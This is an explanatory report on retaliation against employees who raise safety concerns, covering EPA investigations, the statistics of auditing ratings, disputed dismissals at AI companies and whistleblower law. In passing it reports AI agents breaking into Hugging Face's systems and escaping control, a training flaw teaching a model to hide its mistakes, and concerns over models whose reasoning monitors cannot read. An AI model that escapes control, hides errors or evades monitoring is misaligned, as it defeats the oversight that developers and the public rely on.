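A claim can fail even if the alleged treatment occurred. Of the 23 failed claims, ten failed because the alleged treatment did not legally count as a personnel action. Witnesses described shouting and insulting emails, for example, but rudeness rarely qualifies. Three failed because the personnel specialists who rejected a job application had never heard of the applicant. In the other ten, the investigators concluded that the agency would have acted the same way without the disagreements.

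The evidence in that last group was fairly strong. Gallagher lost a senior post to a candidate with management experience, which she lacked. Phillips's supervisor had planned since January 2020 to return Phillips to the work the agency had hired Phillips for, and Phillips thanked the supervisor for it. An interview panel that turned Irwin down for a temporary post praised his technical skills but worried about how he treated colleagues, and it could point to particular incidents, including one that had left a colleague in tears. The science adviser had also called Irwin and other assessors uncollaborative, but he was largely describing how they argued about science.

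The EPA Office of Inspector General also rejected a scientist's claim about a withheld promotion. The supervisor had criticised the scientist's writing and recommended a course, but had not asked for a different conclusion and had even suggested ways to strengthen the scientist's argument against the manufacturer.

PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) lists being passed over for new positions among the wrongs the three scientists suffered, but the investigators upheld none of the claims about those positions.

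The EPA had a policy that protected scientific disagreement itself, so the investigators could check the ratings against it. They could also read the managers' emails. Even so, the findings came nearly four years after the ratings, and a researcher's equity at a frontier AI company could fully vest in that time.

### How often people suffer retaliation

The experiences of five scientists in one agency can't show how common retaliation is. Another way to estimate it is to survey people who have reported wrongdoing, but the results depend heavily on who answers.

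Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns and 200 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 20 per cent. A survey can overstate this rate because people who suffered retaliation may be more willing to answer. If 60 per cent of them respond and only 20 per cent of the others do, 120 of the 280 replies, or 43 per cent, will report retaliation. A survey of current staff can understate the rate. If 80 of the 200 have left the company and everyone else responds, 120 of the 920 replies, or 13 per cent, will report retaliation.

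Surveys also record what people believe happened to them. Marsh could honestly report retaliation when she had lost points for unfinished tests, or miss real retaliation if her manager gave a plausible excuse. A survey that asks about hostility will also count many incidents that an investigator would leave out. In the EPA case, harassment made up five of the 28 claims and none of the findings. Any survey figure therefore needs a description of who received the questions, how many answered and which forms of treatment counted.

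Defining who has raised a concern is also harder among safety researchers, because reporting problems is part of their job and most reports probably cause no conflict. A survey will find a low rate of retaliation if it counts every bug report, but if it counts only formal complaints, most of the people it includes will be those whose managers had already ignored them.

### Concerns raised for protection

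Employers worry that a researcher who expects a low rating could raise a safety concern shortly before her review, so that the rating looks like retaliation. Her manager might then give her an undeserved "Excellent" to avoid a dispute. When the bonus budget is fixed, this leaves less money for her colleagues, who may start to doubt the motives of anyone who raises a concern.

A researcher can use a safety concern to protect her job even where no law prohibits retaliation, because a public accusation would be damaging enough. This is hard to detect, since a weak researcher may also raise a concern sincerely. A concern can also be correct even if the motive is selfish. If Marsh had reported the escaped model only to save her job, the model would still have escaped. The company should therefore investigate the concern and judge the rest of the researcher's work separately.

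One of the EPA cases shows how a manager can do this. The scientist had disputed hazard findings since early 2020 and made eight claims of retaliation, none of which the EPA Office of Inspector General upheld. In June 2020 the supervisor asked for two memos by the end of the week, excused the scientist from some meetings and approved extra hours. The scientist recorded over 180 working hours in July and August but finished neither memo. A review in June 2021 listed seven late assessments, four of them unrelated to scientific disagreements. The supervisor had also consulted a personnel specialist, who recommended addressing the missed deadlines in the performance review.

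Nothing in the findings suggests that this scientist complained for tactical reasons. The disagreements were real, and managers had changed one of the scientist's conclusions after a manufacturer objected. But the supervisor could give a candid rating because the missed deadlines were on record about a year before the complaint to the inspector general. Phillips's supervisor had also alleged lateness but had no such record. A manager who records problems as they occur has less reason to fear a complaint than one who first mentions them in the annual review.

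Records can also be part of the punishment, as the science adviser's remark about Gallagher suggests. If a manager starts documenting every small mistake in the week after a researcher raises a safety concern, a large number of notes is weak evidence of poor performance. The notes would be more convincing if the manager had started them before the concern was raised and kept similar notes on everyone in the team.

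### What an audit can detect

A company can compare the ratings of people who raised concerns with everyone else's. Suppose that 10 per cent of staff get low ratings, but three of the eight researchers who raised a concern do. If raising a concern made no difference, the chance of exactly k low ratings among the eight would be

P(k) = C(8, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of eight. Adding up the results gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column shows the same chances if people who raise concerns really face triple the usual risk of a low rating, or 30 per cent.

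| Low ratings among the eight | Chance at the normal 10% risk | Chance at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% | 94% |
| 2 or more | 19% | 74% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 45% |
| 4 or more | 0.5% | 19% |

Three low ratings would be suspicious by the usual 5 per cent standard, because luck alone produces three or more about 4 per cent of the time. It produces two or more about 19 per cent of the time, so two low ratings would not be suspicious. The audit's outcome therefore depends on one person's rating, which can easily be wrong.

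The audit would also often miss retaliation. Even if raising a concern tripled the risk of a low rating, the audit would have only a 45 per cent chance of finding three or more low ratings. And if five companies with no retaliation each ran this audit, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them found three or more low ratings by luck. An outsider who heard only about that company would get the wrong impression that it had retaliated.

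More cases make a higher risk much easier to detect. If the company collected ratings over several years for 40 people who raised concerns, it would need eight low ratings to meet the 5 per cent standard. If the true risk were 30 per cent, it would find at least eight about 94 per cent of the time. This holds only if the ratings are independent. If one angry director influenced most of them, as the EPA's deputy director and science adviser influenced several, the 40 ratings would provide much less evidence than 40 independent ones.

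A real difference in ratings between researchers who raise concerns and their colleagues can also arise without retaliation. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers do poor work and deserve low ratings. If two of those 10 raise concerns to protect themselves, and six of the other 90 raise ordinary ones, two of the eight people who raised concerns will get low ratings. That is 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent overall. If managers are afraid to rate these eight people candidly, the audit may find no low ratings among them, which would look reassuring even though two of the ratings would be too high.

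Comparing each person's ratings before and after the concern avoids part of this problem, because someone whose work was already poor will have had a low rating before. But ratings contain so much error that a researcher with an unusually high rating will probably get a lower one next time, even if she raises no concern. The auditor should therefore compare her with colleagues who had the same earlier rating, did similar work and raised no concern. A safety team of 20 people may have no such colleagues.

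## Disputed dismissals at AI companies, 2020 to 2026

AI companies keep performance ratings confidential, so outsiders learn about possible retaliation mostly from people who lost their jobs and objected in public. At least ten people who had raised concerns at Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI did so between December 2020 and October 2026. Some were safety researchers, while others studied the social effects of AI, worked on chip design or managed the security of a messaging app. No court or regulator appears to have found that any of the four companies retaliated against them, so the record consists largely of conflicting accounts from the companies and their former employees.

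### Google, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company refused. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also considered an email she had sent to a group of colleagues inappropriate for a manager. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper overlooked relevant work and had reached internal reviewers too late.

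Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked her account, and in February it dismissed her, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She may have broken a rule, and Google may also have enforced it strictly because of her criticism.

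In 2021, Google researchers reported in the journal Nature that their AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip faster than engineers, with results at least as good. Satrajit Chatterjee led a team that disputed this, and Google refused to publish the team's rebuttal, which it said fell short of its standards. Google dismissed him in March 2022 "with cause", a phrase that usually means misconduct, without giving details. Chatterjee sued in California, alleging that Google had punished him for objecting to claims he considered false. Nature later re-examined the article and let it stand with an addendum, which bears on whether Chatterjee was right but does not settle whether Google retaliated against him.

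Google did not publicly base any of these departures on a performance rating. But it criticised Gebru's and Chatterjee's research, much as managers at the Environmental Protection Agency criticised assessments they disagreed with. In a less public dispute, the same criticism could have appeared in a performance review.

### OpenAI, 2024 and January 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself. He says he received a formal warning after sharing with board members a memo that said OpenAI protected its secrets poorly against theft by foreign states. He says OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking a document, which he describes as a set of ideas on safety that he had sent to three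 outside researchers for comment after removing everything sensitive. He also says a personnel official told him the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice-president responsible for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

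In both disputes the employer named a specific act, so Aschenbrenner could argue about whether his document was confidential, and outsiders could form a view.

### Low ratings as the alleged retaliation

Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in federal court in California in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that he repeatedly warned executives about this and other weaknesses. According to his complaint, his managers soon began to criticise his performance and gave him low ratings. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, during its cuts aimed at low performers. He is suing partly under a law that protects employees who report fraud against shareholders.

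Meta says that Baig performed poorly and that several senior engineers also judged his work below expectations. It also says that the federal agency that first handles such complaints dismissed his. The ratings are central to both sides' arguments, because they explain his firing if his managers gave them honestly, but were the start of the retaliation if his managers lowered them because of his warnings.

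In a case like this, the timing of a low rating is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be for an employee who had raised only one concern in three years and got the rating a week later. An employee who raises a concern every month will receive any low rating, fair or unfair, within weeks of raising one. Baig's ratings from before his first warning would be more useful evidence.

Ratings can also support the employee, because a company that has praised someone's work in writing will find it hard to claim later that the work was always bad. In a July 2026 letter, US senator Chuck Grassley cited the "exemplary performance evaluations" of researchers at Meta.

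Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, reports that an engineer sued xAI in a California state court on June 9, 2026, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. According to a law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the engineer, Devin Kim, also warned that Grok could help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that xAI dismissed him days before he was due to present safety recommendations to its leaders, and that he lost equity as a result. He wants damages and a ruling that xAI and SpaceX acted unlawfully.

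The law firm describes the main legal question as whether xAI fired Kim for his concerns or for a legitimate performance-related reason. This description doesn't establish that xAI has accused him of poor work.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at the same time. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identifies them as researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

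All three had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

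By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Wang was mainly concerned about the speed of development. She was one of more than a thousand employees of AI companies who signed a letter in July calling for a slowdown.

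Korbak's contact with outsiders was part of his job. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to OpenAI, its vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

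On September 1, soon after METR published its findings, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of a leak, and its security team questioned several employees, including the three. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him.

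The security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that, on some of the phones, the Signal chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of the leak.

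Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. An employer can reasonably distrust someone who discusses sensitive work on an unapproved channel that erases the record. But a missing message doesn't show that anyone sent a secret, and the deletion removed any evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages basic security practice. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

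### The reasons they received

The three say that OpenAI gave them the reasons for their dismissals only orally. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Korbak as writing that the company cited how he communicated with METR but did not name a message or a date. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

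OpenAI gave Wang a different explanation, telling her that she had accessed an executive's email, according to a report in the Financial Express. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they did not. She says her phone displayed the executive's inbox together with her own, and that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. The company has not explained whether it objected to how Wang used the access or to something else.

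On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and others. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had kept his managers informed.

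OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were about safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter on monitoring. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, records Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

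OpenAI has good reason not to discuss employees' conduct in public, since details could expose the secrets it wants to protect, damage the three people's reputations and become evidence in a lawsuit. But these risks don't explain why it could not tell Korbak privately, in writing, what he had done. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust in its statement without making clear whether the three were ever told what it was.

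Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The security team also questioned other people, although it is unclear how many, or whether any of them lost their jobs. However, OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of closer monitoring on the same day, cited different conduct for Wang than for the other two, and published no evidence against any of them.

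The dispute over the rules is easier to resolve in principle. If OpenAI had a written policy in August prohibiting the use of Signal to contact METR's team, it could show when it issued the policy and to whom. If it wrote the rule afterwards, Korbak was in much the same position as a researcher whose manager chooses the rating criteria after the review year has ended. Neither side appears to have published the policy.

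### The House letter and later events

On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by November 13. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

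The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers", which is an accusation, not a finding. Citing the New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention this when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The account does not show that anyone suffered for the warning, but it describes the conflict between safety work and a launch date that can lead to a bad review.

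By late November, OpenAI did not appear to have published a reply, and none of the three researchers appeared to have sued. Members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter alone. A lawsuit could give the researchers access to the findings of OpenAI's investigation, but it would also let OpenAI's lawyers question them under oath about their deleted messages.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes a case about unsafe testing, brought under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the July attack on a culture that put growth and speed before safety. If a court agreed, its ruling would lend some support to the researchers' general complaint, but it would not show why they lost their jobs.

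OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on the same day. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three former employees said the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September and would make it easy for OpenAI to hide unwelcome facts. They had feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, but METR's first assessment covers only one large training run.

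### Misconduct and performance

The table compares the cases. "Review evidence" includes public praise from the employer, because actual ratings have rarely become public.

| Employee and role | Concern | Company's stated ground | Employee's account | Review evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google ethics co-lead | Risks of language models | Resignation | Fired over paper and email | None known | No suit known |
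| Mitchell, Google ethics co-lead | Treatment of Gebru | Misconduct: moved files | Was documenting how Google treated Gebru | None known | No suit known |
| Chatterjee, Google researcher | Disputed chip-design claims | "With cause" | Fired for objecting | None known | Sued in California |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI researcher | Weak security | Misconduct: leak | Fired over memo to board | None known | No suit known |
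| OpenAI vice-president | Sexual content in ChatGPT | Misconduct: discrimination | Allegation is false | Praised by OpenAI | No suit known |
| Baig, WhatsApp security manager | Access to user data | Poor performance | Low ratings were retaliation | Low ratings | Sued Meta in 2025 |
| Kim, xAI engineer | Grok's safety and bias | Unclear | Fired before presenting his advice | None known | Sued in June 2026 |
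| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI safety staff | Monitoring of models, pace of development | Misconduct: handling of information | Pretext for punishing safety advocacy | Praised by OpenAI | House letter; no suit known |

Seven of the ten people lost their jobs over alleged misconduct, if "with cause" has its usual meaning in Chatterjee's case. Five of those seven cases concerned the handling of information. Only Baig's employer clearly cited poor performance.

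Safety researchers are unusually exposed to accusations of leaking. They know about weaknesses that their employer has good reason to keep secret, and they often need advice from people outside the company who study the same problems. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed sensitive details from a document before sending it to an outside expert. An employer that considers such a document confidential can still call this a leak. Almost any researcher who works closely with outsiders will have sent a message that someone could later object to, so a company that wanted a pretext for dismissal could probably find one.

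The same pattern would also appear if the companies were telling the truth. A researcher who believes that a model could kill people may decide that a confidentiality rule matters less, and companies have to protect designs that competitors and foreign states want to steal. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing how the company treated other employees who broke the same rule but had raised no concerns. If 20 people at OpenAI used Signal to talk to outside researchers, the advocates' account would be much more plausible if only the three of them lost their jobs, and OpenAI's would be much more plausible if it dismissed all 20.

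### Good reviews as evidence of pretext

A good review helps a dismissed employee most when the company cites poor performance. If Marsh had received "Outstanding" in July and her manager had dismissed her for weak research in September, he would have to explain what had changed. If the company had instead dismissed her for copying confidential test results, the rating would be weak evidence that she hadn't copied them.

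Good reviews still have some value in misconduct cases because they rule out the possibility that the employer used a small violation to get rid of someone whose work it disliked. OpenAI has effectively ruled this out for Korbak, Balesni and Wang by saying that it appreciated their contributions to safety and supported their work. The remaining explanations are a serious breach of trust, a minor breach that the company punished too harshly, or retaliation.

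Even in a performance case, a sharp fall in ratings can happen by chance. Suppose two equally good supervisors rate the same employees in successive years, the work stays the same, and the ratings follow a bell curve with a reliability of 0.52. About 1.4 per cent of the people whom the first supervisor put in the top quarter would end up in the bottom tenth under the second. In a company with 10,000 staff, this would happen to about 35 of the 2,500 people in the top quarter in a year, without any retaliation. A few of them would probably have raised a concern between the two reviews.

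A drop in ratings under the same manager is harder to explain by chance, because a manager's ratings tend to be consistent. Something has probably changed, but it may be that the researcher's work suffered because disputes take up time, as they did for Sarah Gallagher at the Environmental Protection Agency. A bad review after good ones therefore needs an explanation, which has to come from the manager's records.

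### Dismissals that stay private

The ten cases are not a representative sample of dismissals at AI companies. They became public because the employee disputed the company's account and a journalist, lawyer or politician took an interest. People who accept a fair dismissal usually have no reason to publicise it. Others may believe their employer punished them but stay quiet because they fear a long lawsuit or need a reference. Some sign agreements that restrict what they can say. In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism for the non-disparagement agreements it had asked departing employees to accept.

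Misconduct may dominate the list because researchers dismissed for it are more likely to dispute their dismissal publicly. Suppose AI companies dismiss 60 safety researchers for poor performance and 20 for misconduct over several years. Disputing a performance dismissal in public reveals a bad rating, so perhaps only one in 20 of those researchers does it. An accusation of leaking can end a career, so perhaps one in four of those dismissed for misconduct contests it openly. The public would then hear of three performance cases and five misconduct cases, even though there were three times as many performance dismissals.

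Good reviews are probably overrepresented too. A lawyer who is paid only after winning will prefer a client with excellent ratings, and a reporter will find that client's story more convincing. Someone with mediocre ratings who suffered retaliation has a weaker case on paper and may never find a lawyer. A researcher who keeps her job but loses a bonus may not find one either, because the amount is usually too small to justify a lawsuit.

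The list also leaves out people whose managers listened to them. If a company delayed a launch because of a researcher's warning and then promoted the researcher, both the warning and the promotion might remain confidential. A company could report how many people raised serious concerns and how many of them it later dismissed, with comparable figures for other staff. The House letter asks OpenAI only whether it has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups, and a company that denies ever doing so can answer "no" without giving figures.

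## Which employees and disclosures the law protects

A researcher who could prove that her employer fired her for speaking up might still lose in court, because laws against retaliation protect only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. Marsh sent her November warning to her own management, and the danger she described probably didn't involve anything illegal. Whether the law protected her depends largely on where she works and how much harm she had reason to expect.

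### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. As published in the California Legislature's *2021 California Code* (2021), it forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An amendment to the section took effect in January 2024, but the opening subdivision has the same wording in the California Legislature's *California § 1102.5* (2026).

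The protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job. Otherwise a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a researcher it pays to find problems. An employer also may not punish someone, or her relatives, because it believes she has made such a report or may make one.

"Reasonable cause" means that an employee can be mistaken about a breach of the law and still be protected, but she has to suspect one. The scoring error that Marsh noticed in August was teaching a model to hide its mistakes, but a company can train a model badly without breaking any law. Section 1102.5 would not have protected her if her manager had resented that report.

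### Dangers that are legal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

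The California Legislature addressed this gap in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on "large" ones, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. More developers have probably passed the threshold since, because newer models tend to use more computing power.

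SB 53 narrows the gap partly by making more conduct illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. LawAI points out that any employee who reasonably suspects a breach of these duties can report it under section 1102.5, whether or not she works on safety.

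Suppose Marsh's company is a large developer whose framework promises that no model will launch until its safeguards have passed a test. If managers decide to launch without the test, Marsh can report the decision as a suspected breach of law. If the framework promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", she probably can't, so vague promises leave staff with less to report.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a grave danger even if the company has broken no law. This protection is much narrower.

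### Covered employees and catastrophic risks

*California § 1107.1* (2025) protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a "catastrophic risk" from the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. *Labor Code section 1107* defines both terms.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

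- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

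These limits exclude much safety research. A researcher might discover that criminals can direct a model to break into hospital networks, but LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks under human direction, however large. If another researcher found that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, even hundreds of deaths would probably not count, because they would happen separately. To be protected, a researcher who had predicted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have needed reason to believe that such an escape could cause harm on the scale the statute requires.

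The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

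Marsh tests whether agents can escape, so she is probably covered. An interpretability researcher's case is harder because she studies how models work, and her company could say that assessing incidents is somebody else's job. According to LawAI, a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The institute expects a court may have to decide, but thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify.

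SB 53 does not protect contractors, even though AI companies often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The law also does not protect outside evaluators or board members.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger, which can exist before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has suffered harm. This seems to misread the law. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the law uses that term to define who is protected (employees responsible for the risk of such incidents), not what they may report.

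### The dispute over SB 53's scope

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Lawmakers narrowed the text between September 2 and 5, 2025, after pressure from AI companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended broad coverage that June. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the changes.

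Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the newspaper, saying that more people would use the protection unfairly if too many qualified, and that companies legitimately feared losing trade secrets. LawAI sees a different advantage in the compromise, because staff whose job covers serious incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

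The concern about trade secrets is weaker because SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press. It protects only reports to officials and to certain people within the company, and it exempts those reports from California's public records rules. A contractor who sent a test result to the attorney general would risk a leak far less than one who posted it online. Gandhi's worry about unfair use also applies to employees, and the requirement of reasonable cause already addresses part of it.

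### Recipients and the internal channel

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the issue. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. LawAI also doubts that reports about lawful dangers will achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

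Under the California Legislature's text, a large frontier developer must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at all times or by giving them written notice once a year.

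This channel could get a warning past a hostile manager, but it may be too slow to do so before a launch. If Marsh used it in early November, the directors might not see her report until the end of December. If only six people had seen her test results, her manager could easily guess who wrote the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author.

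The institute also found that an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion has used the channel correctly but could still have no claim under that section if the company punishes her.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 but has no special protection for employees, who must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law already protects disclosures about what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", as the San Francisco Public Press explains. It also covers former employees and many contractors. It has no 50-victim threshold, and according to LawAI, significant harm to a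 single person can be enough.

A researcher in New York has wider protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco, although New York passed no AI whistleblower law. The New York researcher can report to a supervisor or a public body, but normally has to raise the problem with her employer before going to the public body.

It is unclear whether Illinois SB 315, the state's law on frontier models, itself protects employees. Even if it does not, staff there would have some protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered disclosures about substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety, as well as breaches of law.

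### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal laws protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as the fraud against shareholders that Attaullah Baig says he reported at WhatsApp. The federal law that protects reports of any substantial and specific danger covers only government employees.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would change this for AI. The bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise discriminating against a covered person for reporting what that person reasonably believes to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a failure that could let someone, such as a foreign power, steal AI technology. A violation can be a breach of federal AI law or a company's failure to respond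 properly to a specific danger to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The federal bill S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect many of the people California's SB 53 leaves out. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's standard for dangers much better suited to AI than SB 53's, because courts have not interpreted the same wording in the law for government employees to require a catastrophe.

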